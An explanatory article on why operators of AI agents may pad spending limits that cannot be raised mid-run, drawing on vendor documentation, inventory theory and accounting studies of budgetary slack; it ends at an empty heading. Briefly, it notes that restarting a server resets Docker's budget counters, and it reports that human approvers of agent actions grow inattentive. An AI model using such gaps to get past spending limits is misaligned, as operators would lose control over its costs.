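# Budget padding when AI task limits cannot be raised mid-run

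## What is a limit that cannot be raised mid-run, and when is it padded?

Budget padding is the practice of asking for more money, time or other resources than a task should need. Accountants have long studied it in companies, and the question of padding now arises for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents can spend a good deal before anyone notices, and Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed cases of overspending. Many people who run agents therefore put limits on them. A fixed limit is one that software enforces and nobody can raise until the agent has finished or stopped. Whoever sets it has to estimate beforehand how much the task will need, and may set the limit high in case the estimate is too low.

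### What an agent spends

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from when it starts until it finishes or is cut off. The operator is the person or team that sets the agent's limit and wants the task finished.

In a run, the language model receives the task and produces text. If the text requests a tool, software runs the tool and returns the result to the model for another turn. This loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent told to fix the failing tests for one file of a program. In its first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the file and the tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they all pass. In the fourth, it reports the result. A limit of two turns would have stopped the agent after it had read the files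 but before it had fixed anything.

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Microsoft, in a post about its cost-control system TokenOps, writes the bill for a run as a sum over all its model calls:

cost of a run = sum of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The number of calls depends on how many times the loop repeats and how many helper agents work in parallel. Nobody knows either number at the start, because the agent's next step depends on what its tools return. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 programming tasks four times each. Token use on the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30, although a model's most expensive run usually cost about twice as much as its cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) therefore updates its forecast while the agent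 works.

Operators can limit tokens, time and actions as well as money. *Budget*, a manual page for Docker's agent software, describes caps on dollars, tokens and working time. Anthropic's software can also cap turns, and LangChain's agent software can cap tool calls, either across all tools or for a single named one. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for writing agent programs, tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars, and the run stops once any capped amount runs out.

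Some limits apply to what an agent does in the outside world. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes how an operator can cap an agent's total payments and set an expiry time, for instance $100 and 60 minutes, after which Amazon's cloud service denies further payments. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a limit on actions that nobody can fully undo, such as payments, deletions and the release of new code. Each action counts against the limit according to the loss likely to remain after any refund or repair.

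### Fixed and raisable limits

Docker's software, for example, enforces a fixed limit. Suppose an operator allows an agent $0.03 for command-line work. The software adds up the cost of each turn and compares the total with the limit before the next turn begins. If the total is $0.0290, another turn starts, and that turn might bring the total to $0.0312. The software then cuts off the run, reports that it used $0.0312 of $0.0300, and names the setting responsible. It does not offer to continue, so the operator has to edit the agent's settings to get a higher limit. Helper agents assigned to the same budget draw on the same $0.03, so handing work to them does not increase the budget.

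The same product does show a prompt offering to continue when the agent reaches a cap on the number of loop iterations. Docker explains the difference by saying that a budget is a ceiling the operator set deliberately. However, the budget counters are kept in the program's memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero, even for a stored conversation that the operator then resumes. Someone with control of the server could therefore get around the limit by restarting it.

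Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a raisable limit, which an authorised person can increase during a run. A run that reaches its cap pauses and keeps its history and working files. Work resumes automatically if the operator removes the cap or raises it above what the run has already spent. Each such increase is a top-up. If the cap is set too low, the run is delayed until the operator decides what to do, whereas the operator can lose the whole run if a fixed limit is too low.

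### When the software checks, and over what period

Docker and Anthropic both check spending between steps, once the cost of the last step is known, so the final total can exceed the limit. In an example from Anthropic, a run with a 50-cent cap pauses at 53 cents. LiteLLM relays agents' calls to models, and its manual, *Agent Iteration Budgets*, shows a $5 limit taking effect at $5.0032. Docker advises operators to leave a little headroom, which here means setting the limit somewhat below the most they can afford to spend.

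The alternative is to set money aside before each call. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, distinguishes checking that the next call fits the budget from reserving the most it could use and settling the difference afterwards. Khan built a reservation system for dollars that refuses any call whose estimated cost would break the cap. This prevents overspending as long as the estimates are high enough, so the default method estimated high and reserved four to six times the actual cost.

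Suppose a run costs $5.00 in total, and the software reserves $0.50 for the last call, which costs only $0.10. The earlier calls have used $4.90, so any limit below $5.40 stops the run before its last call. A $5.40 limit is therefore not padded, even though it is $0.40 more than the run costs.

Checking a payment or deletion after it happens is too late. Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents reacting to the same price rise, with a safety switch that halted them once observed losses reached the organisation's risk limit. Losses reached 1.03 times that limit when information was instant and 2.2 times when it arrived late. AWS's service avoids this problem for payments by comparing each request with the remaining budget before the transaction proceeds, according to NCFA, a Canadian fintech association.

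Limits also differ in the period they cover. Many organisations cap what a team or account may spend in a month. Microsoft argues that such a cap cannot stop a runaway run, because the total it acts on is known only after the run ends. A monthly cap enforced live would do better, but one faulty run could still use up the month's allowance.

A per-run limit has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit the total across many runs. In Mohammadi's simulation, every agent stayed within its own purchasing limits, but together they reached 2.4 times the organisation's risk limit on average. Spending can also be miscounted within a single run. Microsoft found in a test that two agents sharing a run each tracked their own spending separately against a $2 limit, so together they could have spent $4.

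### Why anyone would forbid increases

Suppose a run starts with a $40 limit. When the money runs out, the agent seems nearly done, and spending another $20 to save $40 of work seems reasonable. At $60 the same reasoning applies, with more work to save. After five top-ups of $20, the limit is $140. The operator might well have refused that limit at the outset, even though each approval looked reasonable.

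Economists call this pattern the soft budget constraint, a concept János Kornai introduced to explain shortages under socialism. *Soft Budget Constraint* (Roland, 2018) summarises the modern reading, in which a funder wants to commit to no bailout but grants one when the time comes. A fixed limit makes the commitment hold because the funder cannot raise it later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one such request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people look harder at a whole task than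 at its next step.

These figures concern commands, and Anthropic published them to support replacing the requests with an automated check. Approving a few more cents every several minutes of a run would probably tire people in this way, but approving one or two large top-ups would not.

Granting top-ups may also become a habit, because each one that does no harm makes the next easier to grant. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when an organisation relaxes its safety rules without bad consequences and comes to treat the relaxed standard as normal. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay that applies the idea to AI. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, the Amazon security engineer Eric Brandwine applies it to people who repeatedly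 approve agents' actions, and expects their care to decline quickly.

Some designs allow exceptions without raising the limit. In Mohammadi's proposal, an authority can approve an action that the budget would block, but the software charges it to a separate, audited account and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged.

### Buffer, padding and safety margin

Suppose an operator expects a run to use $40. Similar runs have sometimes needed $60, so a $20 buffer for uncertainty is sensible. If the operator sets the limit at $100, the remaining $40 is padding, the part of a limit beyond expected use and a justified buffer.

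Now suppose a faulty run does unacceptable damage once it has spent more than $90. That $90 is the harm threshold, and the safety margin is the harm threshold minus the limit. A limit of $60 leaves a margin of $30, but a limit of $100 makes the margin minus $10, so a faulty run can do the damage before the software stops it.

The $100 alone does not reveal any of this. A second task may have the same expected use but a far less predictable course.

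| | Routine update | Unfamiliar fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use | $40 | $40 |
| Justified buffer | $20 | $60 |
| Padding | $40 | $0 |
| Limit | $100 | $100 |
| Harm threshold | $90 | $90 |
| Safety margin | −$10 | −$10 |

The bill afterwards does not show which limit is padded either, because if both runs go as expected, each has a utilisation (the share of its limit that a run uses) of 40%. Telling the two cases apart takes a record of many similar runs and a judgement about how bad a cut-off would be compared with an unused allowance. The table also shows that padding and danger are separate. The limit for the unfamiliar fault contains no padding but is still above the harm threshold, so trimming padding cannot make that run safe. With a harm threshold of $500, the padded limit on the routine update would do little harm.

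Accountants call it budgetary slack when a budget holder requests more resources than they expect to need, or holds back performance. AccountingTools' *Budgetary slack definition* gives the example of a manager whose maintenance costs are usually around $50,000 and who budgets $70,000. Whether the extra $20,000 is padding in the narrower sense depends on how much those costs vary, which the example does not specify.

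Managers may not distinguish slack from contingency. *Rethinking budgetary slack as budget risk management*, a small study of a single organisation in Egypt, found that managers did not recognise the notion of slack but did keep a "contingency", which both superiors and subordinates considered rational. For the same reason, asking operators whether they pad their limits would probably not give a reliable answer.

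### Three motives for a high limit

Fear of being cut off is the motive for padding most closely tied to the rule that limits can't be raised mid-run. If a run hits its limit just short of completion, the operator can't add money to finish it. An operator who asked for $60 must then pay the bill and may have no result, when a $100 limit would have let the task finish.

Operators don't know in advance how much a run will need, whether or not its limit can be raised. Bai and colleagues asked models to forecast their own token use and found that the forecasts ran too low and had correlations with actual use of at most 0.39. Human experts' ratings of difficulty were a weak guide too. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews such studies, adds that consumption depends on the model and the software built around it, so experience with one set-up may not carry over to another. An operator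 who can raise the limit mid-run can start low and adjust as the need becomes clearer, but one who can't must allow for the uncertainty in advance. That allowance is a buffer, and it becomes padding only where it exceeds what the uncertainty warrants.

The wish for spare resources has little to do with cut-offs, so making the limit raisable would not remove this reason to pad. AccountingTools mentions that an inflated budget can free up funds for unexpected expenses and makes it easier to stay within the total. An operator might likewise want room for extra attempts or other work. This motive should be weaker where an unused allowance expires with the run, but Docker's budgets cover a whole session of messages, so money left over from one request can pay for the next.

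A high fixed limit is therefore poor evidence by itself against the rule. The useful comparison is with the limit the same operator would have set for the same task if mid-run increases had been allowed. The questions are whether forbidding increases leads operators to set higher limits and, if so, whether those limits are so much higher that the protection is lost.

A rule against raising limits mid-run can lead people to set higher limits that still protect against harm. For example, if the rule leads someone to set a limit of $80 instead of $60, and the harm threshold is $90, the limit still protects better than a $60 limit that is raised to $140 during the run. No known study directly compares fixed and raisable limits on AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from older settings with similar rules, mainly company budgets and supercomputers that stop jobs at a preset time.

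## Why would forbidding increases push the limit up?

A higher limit lets a faulty run waste more money, but it also makes a run less likely to be cut off before it finishes. If nobody can raise the limit mid-run, each cut-off does more damage, so operators have reason to set a higher limit at the start.

### The cost of a limit

Let X be the uncertain amount a run will need, and let B be the limit. The density f describes how likely each value of X is: f(B) is roughly the chance that the run needs an amount within the next dollar above B. Each dollar of limit costs the operator h, and a cut-off costs K. The expected cost of choosing B is then

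expected cost = h·B + K·P(X > B)

where P(X > B) is the chance that the run needs more than its limit.

Adding one dollar to the limit costs h. It saves the run only if the run's needs fall within that dollar, so the average saving is K·f(B). The operator should keep adding dollars while the saving exceeds the cost, and stop where

K·f(B) = h

The derivative of the expected cost is h − K·f(B). The best limit is a point where this derivative is zero and the density f is falling. If f is rising there, the point is a maximum of the expected cost rather than a minimum.

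Now suppose that the limit is raisable, and that one top-up always lets the run finish. The top-up costs r, which covers the operator's attention, the delay and the risk of putting in more money. Hitting the limit now costs r instead of K, so the condition becomes

r·f(B) = h

Losing a run is usually worse than having to approve a top-up, so K is larger than r and h/K is smaller than h/r. The operator with the fixed limit therefore has to set it higher, where the density is lower.

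The meaning of h is less obvious, because providers charge for what an agent uses, not what it may use. But a high limit can tie up money, require someone's approval, and let a faulty run spend more. If one run in twenty went wrong and spent its whole limit, each extra dollar of limit would cost about five cents on average.

### A worked example

Suppose the median run costs $10 and costs follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of runs then cost between $3.70 and $27, and a few cost far more. Let h = $0.05, K = $200 and r = $5.

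Writing z for ln(B/10), the condition for the fixed limit becomes

z²/2 + z = ln(K / (10·h·√(2π))) = ln(159.6) = 5.07

The solution is z = −1 + √(1 + 2 × 5.07) = 2.34, so B is 10·e^2.34, or about $104. 1% of runs need more than that. If the limit can be raised, r replaces K, the right-hand side falls to 1.38, and z is 0.94. The best limit is then about $26, which covers 83% of runs.

The fixed limit is thus only four times as high, even though a cut-off costs forty times as much as a top-up. At $26, one more dollar has about a 1 in 100 chance of being the one that lets the run finish. For an operator who would otherwise pay $5 for a top-up, that chance is worth five cents, the same as the cost of adding the dollar to the limit. For an operator who would otherwise lose $200, it is worth $2, so that operator keeps raising the limit until the chance has dropped to 1 in 4,000.

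Keeping the limit at $26 after losing the right to raise it would be an expensive mistake. The expected cost would be about $36 per run, compared with about $7 at $104. (These figures leave out what a doomed run spends before it stops. Counting that lowers the best fixed limit slightly, to about $97.)

A limit equal to the best forecast, the median, would do even worse, since half of all runs exceed it. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) makes the same point about supercomputers, where users must state a maximum running time for each job. A forecast with balanced errors can fall short for nearly half of the jobs. A job loses its progress if its limit is too short, while a limit that is too long mostly adds slack, so users ask for more time than they expect to need.

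### Whether the extra $78 is padding

On these assumptions, none of the $104 limit is padding. An average run costs about $16.50, and the uncertainty and the cost of a cut-off justify keeping the rest as a buffer. The limit would be right for this operator, even though an outsider who saw most runs finish below $20 might think it absurdly generous.

Part of the $104 limit is padding if the operator overstates K, the cost of a cut-off. Suppose a cut-off really costs $50, but the operator treats it as costing $200 because an unfinished task is embarrassing. The justified limit is then about $66, so nearly $40 of the $104 is padding. The justified limit is also about $66 if K really is $200 but each dollar of limit costs 20 cents once harm to other people is counted. The formula depends only on the ratio of K to h, the cost of each dollar of limit, so ignoring three quarters of h raises the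 limit as much as quadrupling K.

If a larger limit has no drawback for the operator (h = 0), the expected cost is K·P(X > B), which falls with every increase in B. The best choice is therefore the highest value the software accepts. The same is true if the limit can be raised mid-run, because a high enough starting limit saves the operator from having to top it up. So if operators choose the maximum in such cases, the ban on increases doesn't explain it.

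### Ordering stock before demand is known

This calculation is a version of the newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in operations research. A newspaper seller orders the day's papers in the morning, cannot get more later, and throws away what is left. Suppose a paper costs the seller 50 cents and sells for 70. One more paper is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 5/7. If demand averages 50 papers with a standard deviation of 20, the best order is about 39.

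An unsold paper wastes 50 cents and a missed sale loses only 20, so the seller orders less than average demand. The size of the order depends on how the cost of ordering too little compares with the cost of ordering too much, so having to commit in advance does not by itself lead to a large order. In the agent example, a cut-off costs 4,000 times as much as a dollar of limit.

The two problems also differ in whether the loss grows with the shortage. The seller loses 20 cents for each missing paper, but an operator may lose the whole run whether the budget was one dollar short or fifty. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, used a penalty for running out that had a fixed part and a part that grew with the shortage. When only the fixed part applies, their condition for the best stock is the same as K·f(B) = h, including the requirement that the density be falling.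 Caplice (2006), in *Inventory Management*, a set of MIT lecture slides, also gives separate rules for a cost per stockout and a cost per missing unit.

Arrow and colleagues recognised that organisations can estimate such penalties only roughly. They suggested checking an estimate by calculating the probability of running out that it implies. For normally distributed demand, with stock measured in standard deviations, a penalty of 100 times the unit cost implies a 0.3% chance of running out, and a penalty of 10 times implies about 5%.

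The same check could help expose padding. An operator in the worked example who sets a fixed limit of $150 accepts a cut-off in only about 1 run in 300, and acts as if each cut-off cost about $735. If nobody can explain why losing a run would be that bad, the limit is probably padded. The check requires knowing how often very expensive runs occur, and most operators will have little data on that. After 20 similar runs, there is still about an 80% chance that none has cost more than $104.

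Inventory researchers have also studied sellers who can buy more stock after their first order. *On the newsboy problem with an emergency supply option* (1996) finds that the best first order is smaller when an emergency supply exists, just as the best starting limit is lower when the limit can be raised. *Stochastic Load Balancing with Machine Reservations* (2026) describes a related model by Chen, Megow, Rischke and Stougie, in which a planner reserves cheap time slots before knowing how long jobs will take and can buy more expensive ones afterwards.

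Unlike that planner, who knows the true need when making the second purchase, an operator in the middle of a run still has to estimate it. The first top-up may be too small, and several top-ups cost more than one. A raisable limit is therefore less attractive than the simple model suggests, and the best starting limit is higher.

These results all assume that operators calculate the best limit. In laboratory versions of the newsvendor problem, people tend to order too close to average demand. If operators do the same, their fixed limits will be lower than $104, and the ban on increases will raise limits by less than the formula predicts.

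### When the gap shrinks or reverses

The fourfold gap depends heavily on how unpredictable the runs are. The best limits below assume the same costs and a median of $10.

| Log standard deviation | Range of the middle two thirds of runs | Raisable limit | Fixed limit | Fixed ÷ raisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.70 to $27 | $26 | $104 | 4.0 |
| 1/3 | $7.20 to $14 | $19 | $29 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | $9 to $11 | $13 | $14.50 | 1.1 |

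The middle row may be the most realistic for a task the operator has run before. Bai and colleagues usually found a twofold spread between a model's runs on the same task, which would fit a log standard deviation of around a third. For an unfamiliar task, the operator is also unsure of the median, so the first row is a better guide.

Cheap restarts also narrow the gap. If resuming the work after a cut-off costs the operator $5, then K equals r and both limits are $26. Even without saved work, a second attempt with a higher limit may be acceptable. *Reservation Strategies for Stochastic Jobs* studies users who pay for increasingly long time slots until one is long enough for the job to finish. Such a user may sensibly start with a slot that may be too short. A K of $200 therefore suits a task where a second attempt would come too late or the first has left something half done.

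Top-ups may be less dependable than in the model, and a raisable limit is not much different from a fixed one if nobody is available to raise it. Suppose the approver refuses one request in ten, and a refusal ends the run. Reaching the limit then costs $5 plus a tenth of $200, or $25 on average, and the best raisable limit doubles to about $52.

At the other extreme, top-ups can be so easy that the starting limit no longer matters. In the worked example, once a top-up costs less than about $1, the cheapest choice is a limit of zero, so the operator starts the run with no allowance and approves money when the agent requests it. Similarly, under Caplice's rule for stock, the safety stock drops to the smallest amount that management permits when the cost per stockout is low enough. A low starting limit of this kind doesn't show restraint, because the operator has only postponed the spending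 decision until the run.

The prediction reverses when r is larger than K. An operator who launches hundreds of small, disposable runs may prefer losing one to interrupting an engineer at night. If the limit can be raised and someone is expected to respond, this operator sets it high enough to avoid the interruption. If the limit is fixed, a run that reaches it ends without interrupting anyone, so the operator can set it lower.

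The effect also depends on who sets the limit. A finance team that is held responsible for overspending but not for unfinished work has a low K and a high h, so it would pick a low limit under either rule. Banning increases would then cause more cut-offs without changing the limits, at least until operators learned to ask that team for more.

### The soft budget constraint

So far X has been the same under both rules, which assumes that a run's needs don't depend on how easily the operator can get more money. Kornai's work on the soft budget constraint gives a reason to doubt this. The socialist firms he studied expected the state to cover their losses, so they paid little attention to profit. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) note in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* that economists also use the concept to analyse market economies. If the same thing happens with AI agents, operators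 who count on top-ups will start tasks that aren't worth their full cost, or take less care to keep their costs down.

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows how a rescue can be sensible when it happens but still do harm because people expect it. In the paper's model, a bank lends to entrepreneurs without knowing whose project is good. A good project finishes after one period, while a poor one needs a second loan of the same size and is worth less than the two loans combined.

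If a poor project needs two $100 loans to finish and then repays $150, the bank loses $50 by funding it. But once the bank has lent the first $100, it can either lose all of it or lend another $100 and recover $150. The second loan cuts the bank's loss from $100 to $50, so the bank makes it. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and apply. They would stay away if they expected the bank to refuse, because in the model an entrepreneur gains from a finished project and loses from an abandoned one.

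The bank would like to promise never to lend twice, but the promise isn't believable. Dewatripont and Maskin show that splitting the capital between two banks can make it believable. The second bank cannot see how carefully the first has supervised the project, so the first has less reason to supervise carefully. The finished project is then worth less, and if its value falls below $100, nobody will pay for the second period. A fixed limit on an agent avoids this loss of value.

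This discipline also has a drawback in the model, because small banks that cannot fund a second period turn away even the slow projects that are very profitable. Capable entrepreneurs then choose quick projects with modest returns. The equivalent for AI agents would be an operator who avoids long but valuable tasks because they might not fit within a fixed limit.

In the worked example, the operator's average cost, including what the runs themselves spend, is about $23 per run with the $104 fixed limit and about $19 with the $26 raisable one. The raisable limit would lose this advantage if the prospect of top-ups made every run use roughly 25% more. This break-even point counts only the operator's own costs. Including harm to others could raise or lower it, depending on how far above $26 the top-ups would go and where the harm threshold lies.

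Each theory leaves out the choice that the other studies, so the two aren't direct rivals. In the newsvendor model, the operator chooses the limit, but the run's needs are taken as given. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, entrepreneurs decide whether to bring a poor project, but the first loan is fixed at one period's worth of capital, so they cannot answer a ban on second loans by asking for twice as much at the start. An operator can, and so can a manager drawing up next year's budget.

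## Do managers pad company budgets more when the budget cannot be revised?

A manager who asks for next year's money usually knows more about the work than the person who approves the request. If a job will cost $45 but head office knows only that such jobs cost between $40 and $60, the manager can ask for $60, do the job for $45, and keep the other $15 or spend it on something else. Accounting researchers have studied such requests for decades and can explain fairly well why people ask for too much. It is less clear whether people ask for more when nobody will revise the budget later, and the most relevant studies seem to contradict each other.

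### How slack arises

Many experiments on slack use a model that Antle and Eppen published in 1985, which Douthit and Stevens (2015) describe in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*. A superior and a subordinate both know what a project will earn and how likely each possible cost is, but only the subordinate learns the actual cost. The subordinate then submits a budget, and the superior decides whether to fund it. If the superior funds it, the superior receives the earnings minus the budget, and the subordinate keeps the budget minus the actual cost. If both care only about money, the subordinate requests the highest possible amount regardless of the actual cost, and the superior accepts any request that leaves a profit.

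Real people often ask for less than that. Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, gave people the role of managers who knew their production costs and requested funding from head office. Head office approved every request, and the managers kept whatever they didn't need. Even so, they often stopped short of the maximum. Evans and colleagues scored each request as

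honesty = 1 − (budgeted cost − actual cost) / (maximum budget − actual cost)

A manager scores 1 for reporting the true cost and 0 for asking for the maximum. In the example above, a request for $51 would include $6 of slack out of a possible $15 and score 0.6.

Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, used a similar set-up to test whether people pad more when a colleague also benefits. They recruited 174 students at Georgia Tech and paired each manager with an assistant. In each of six rounds, the manager learned a production cost between 4,000 and 6,000 units of play money and requested a budget. An imaginary head office approved every request and never learned the true cost. Some managers kept all the slack, while others had to give half to the assistant. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that every manager earned 83 cents for each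 100 units of slack.

Managers who kept all the slack added 975 units on average, for an honesty score of 0.19, while those who shared it added 1,093 and scored 0.10. The difference is modest and was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Whether the assistant could see the true cost made no difference. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 of the 44 managers who shared the slack said they thought their assistant wanted an inflated budget.

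A second experiment, with 90 students, suggests that this assumption helped managers excuse the padding to themselves. Every manager had the same cost and could add up to 1,257 units to the budget, with half of any padding going to an assistant. Managers who learned that their assistant preferred an honest budget added 473 units on average. Those who learned that their assistant preferred an inflated budget added 970, and those who heard nothing about their assistant's preference added 939.

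These experiments measure how much extra money managers take when they can do so safely. Every manager knew the true cost before making a request, and nobody could run out of money halfway through a job, so all of the slack was padding rather than a buffer against uncertainty. The experiments therefore leave out the fear of being cut off, which is the motive that a fixed limit would strengthen.

### The power to refuse a request

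Budget slack falls sharply when someone can reject the request. In *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, Schatzberg and Stevens (2008) had 96 MBA students take turns as producers and supervisors. The producer proposed a production target and earned 60 cents plus 5 cents for each unit above it, so a low target paid better than a high one. Slack here means a target below expected output, rather than a cost estimate above the true cost. The producer also chose privately between low effort, with an expected output of 6 units, and high effort, which raised expected output to 8 units but cost the producer an extra 15 cents.

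When the supervisor had to accept the target, slack averaged 82% of expected output the first time students played the producer and 91% the second time. When the supervisor could reject the target, slack averaged 38% the first time and 40% the second. A rejection left both players with 50 cents for the round, so it was a credible threat. Supervisors rejected about a third of the targets.

Supervisors still allowed more slack than purely selfish players would have. If both players had cared only about money, slack would have settled at 33% and producers would always have chosen low effort. But supervisors who tolerated more slack expected more effort in return, and on average they got it. Their expected earnings were about 59 cents per round instead of the predicted 50, while producers earned about as much as predicted. A company may therefore have a reason to tolerate some slack, if the slack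 works as a reward for effort that nobody can observe.

A superior's power to reject a request might also change how subordinates think about it. Rankin, Schwartz and Young had earlier found in an experiment that people padded less when they had to state the project's cost as a fact rather than propose how to split the profit. The effect disappeared when the superior could reject the request, perhaps because people then saw it as an opening bid in a negotiation. Douthit and Stevens repeated the test with the superior's earnings hidden from the subordinate, as they usually are in companies, and honesty again had a strong effect. Superiors were also more likely to reject a request if it came with a claim about the cost than if a request of the same size did not.

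In the wider literature, slack generally rises with the gap between what the subordinate and the superior know. Social norms and concern for fairness or reputation reduce slack, but general ethical concern doesn't seem to. Letting managers help set their own budgets can increase or reduce slack, while paying them for accurate forecasts tends to reduce it. Schatzberg and Stevens found the same difference between fairness and ethics in their questionnaire. They suggest that students who, as supervisors, had seen a lot of slack came to regard it as normal.

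In these experiments, the superior approves or rejects a budget request before the work begins, and nobody can ask for more afterwards. The results show that a review at the start reduces padding, but the experiments didn't test what happens when a company rules out later revision and changes nothing else.

### What counts as a rigid budget

Surveys of real companies come closer to that question, but "rigid" and "tight" can mean several things in them. Van der Stede (2001), in *Measuring 'tight budgetary control'*, developed a questionnaire to measure how tightly companies use their budgets. Dahlan, Md Auzair and Wan Ibrahim (2007), in *Tight Budgetary Control, Business Strategy, External Environment and Firm Performance*, list its five components. Under tight control, top managers

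- put a lot of emphasis on meeting the budget;
- do not easily accept revisions during the year;
- take an interest in individual lines of the budget;
- have little tolerance for deviations from interim targets; and
- communicate intensively about the budget.

Only the reluctance to accept revisions resembles a fixed limit, and even that is weaker than a ban. Refusing revisions is also separate from examining individual budget lines, since a company could do either without the other.

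Companies that are reluctant to revise their budgets also seem to watch them closely. Dahlan and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 61 senior managers at Indonesian manufacturers. They dropped the components on deviations and communication because answers to the questions within each were too inconsistent. Of the other three, emphasis on the budget had a correlation of 0.83 with their common factor, reluctance to revise 0.74, and interest in detail 0.58. If companies with high overall scores have less slack, the cause could therefore be the reluctance to revise or the close attention that usually comes with it.

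The best-known survey result comes from *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls* (Van der Stede, 2000), which covered 153 general managers of business units and found less slack where control was more rigid. However, managers under rigid control also focused more on matters that affect short-term results. They may have had less room to hide money and so looked for other ways to meet their targets. If something similar happened with AI agents, an operator under pressure to keep limits low might skip tests that would have prevented trouble later.

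It is hard to tell how much of this result is causal. More profitable units faced less rigid control, as did units that competed by offering something distinctive rather than by keeping costs low. Head office may leave successful units alone, and success may also give them more slack. Van der Stede's statistical model allowed for past performance and strategy, but these two factors explained only 4.8% of the variation in control, according to Taylor's (2004) summary of the study. Companies must have had many other reasons for choosing rigid or loose control, and some of those could also have affected slack.

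By contrast, *Budgeting and the propensity to create budgetary slack* (Merchant, 1985) found that managers seemed more inclined to create slack when a tight budget forced them to keep making adjustments to avoid overspending. Leavins and colleagues later found a moderate positive relationship between budgetary pressure and slack. Taylor nevertheless cites Merchant as evidence that stronger controls reduce slack, because a company that pays attention to its budget will notice any slack and remove it. Both claims can be true, since a budget can be hard to meet without anyone examining it closely.

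### Strict budgets with and without scrutiny

For *Budgetary Slack in Ireland*, Prendergast (1999) collected 74 usable questionnaires from managers at four companies in the west of Ireland and conducted 25 interviews. Across the four companies, emphasis on the budget had no significant relationship with slack, but the interviews suggest that this overall result hid very different situations.

At one North American telecoms firm, top management insisted that every plant meet its cost budget whatever happened during the year. The managers of individual cost centres said that some slack was therefore "essential". The firm had the highest slack score of the four companies, about 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 6. This is the closest case in this literature to a fixed limit on an AI agent, because managers had to cover surprises out of money they had requested in advance. Some of what Prendergast counted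 as slack was probably a sensible buffer, since managers could not freely spend money they might need later.

An Irish agribusiness company put even more emphasis on the budget but had the lowest slack score, about 2.5. Its finance staff understood what drove each unit's costs and compared every request with last year's budget and any other benchmark they could find. Describing the finance department's knowledge, one manager said there was "no slack or opportunity for slack". Managers were also reluctant to propose a budget that senior management might ridicule.

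The other North American company, a software firm, had the second-lowest score. It was losing money, and its managers knew that head office could compare their costs with outside suppliers' prices. One of them said that "you look a Wally if you come in say 20 per cent under budget" (a Wally is a fool). A large underspend was embarrassing there because it showed that the manager had asked for too much.

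Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and three of them were in financial decline at the time, so they may have watched costs more closely than usual. But *The interactive effects of different accounting controls on subordinates' behaviour and performance* (Lau, 1998) found a similar pattern in a larger survey of 104 managers at Australian manufacturers, half in production and half in marketing. Lau asked how much their departments emphasised setting and meeting tight targets, and how much they used cost control, which meant separate cost centres, analysis of deviations from the budget, and monitoring of tasks. Four other questions measured how inclined each manager was to create slack.

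The table shows the average scores for production managers. A higher score means a stronger inclination to create slack.

| | Weak cost control | Strong cost control |
|---|---|---|
| Less emphasis on tight targets | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| More emphasis on tight targets | 16.2 | 11.8 |

Slack was highest under strict targets with weak cost control and lowest under strict targets with strong cost control. Lau argues that strict targets give managers a reason to pad and close monitoring makes padding hard to conceal, so managers under strict targets can still get away with padding if they are not closely monitored. He suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed because they did not account for this combination.

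The figure of 16.2 comes from only five managers, since few departments combined strict targets with weak cost control. Lau's main test, though, used the full range of scores for all 52 production managers. His model explained 8% of the variation in slack, and 20% when he allowed the effect of strict targets to vary with cost control. Stricter targets went with more slack when the cost-control score was below about 14, and with less slack above that. The scores ran from 7 to 21, so the switch occurred well within the observed range.

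The pattern did not hold for marketing managers. Among them, stricter targets were associated with less slack, and the strength of cost control made no significant difference. Lau attributes this to marketing departments caring more about revenue than costs. That is plausible, but the evidence for his theory still comes from only half of his sample.

Ordinary monitoring may also miss padding because it focuses on overspending. Prendergast cites a study by Brownell that found managers' overruns were more than five times as likely to attract attention as their underspends. A company that investigates only overruns gives its managers a reason to pad and is unlikely to catch them. At the Irish agribusiness company, by contrast, finance staff questioned the budget request before the year began.

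### What managers admit

The surveys all rely on managers' self-reports. In Prendergast's survey, 84% of responses agreed with statements implying that colleagues put slack in their budgets, but only about a quarter of managers gave answers that implied slack in their own. One manager at the fourth company, a public utility, told him "I don't put in slack!" and then conceded that projects probably did get dropped at the end of the year if they would have pushed spending over budget.

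Managers have more reason to deny slack if their superiors disapprove of it, even in an anonymous survey. Some of the apparent reduction in slack under rigid control could therefore come from managers admitting to less of it. This bias would not explain why managers at the telecoms company openly called slack essential. They seem to have thought the rule was unreasonable and slack was a fair response to it.

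The questions also don't separate padding from a justified buffer. Prendergast and Lau both asked managers whether their budgets were safely attainable, and a manager with a justified buffer might give the same answer as one with a padded budget. So if managers under strict budgets report more slack, some of the increase may be a justified buffer.

### When refusing to revise brings requests down

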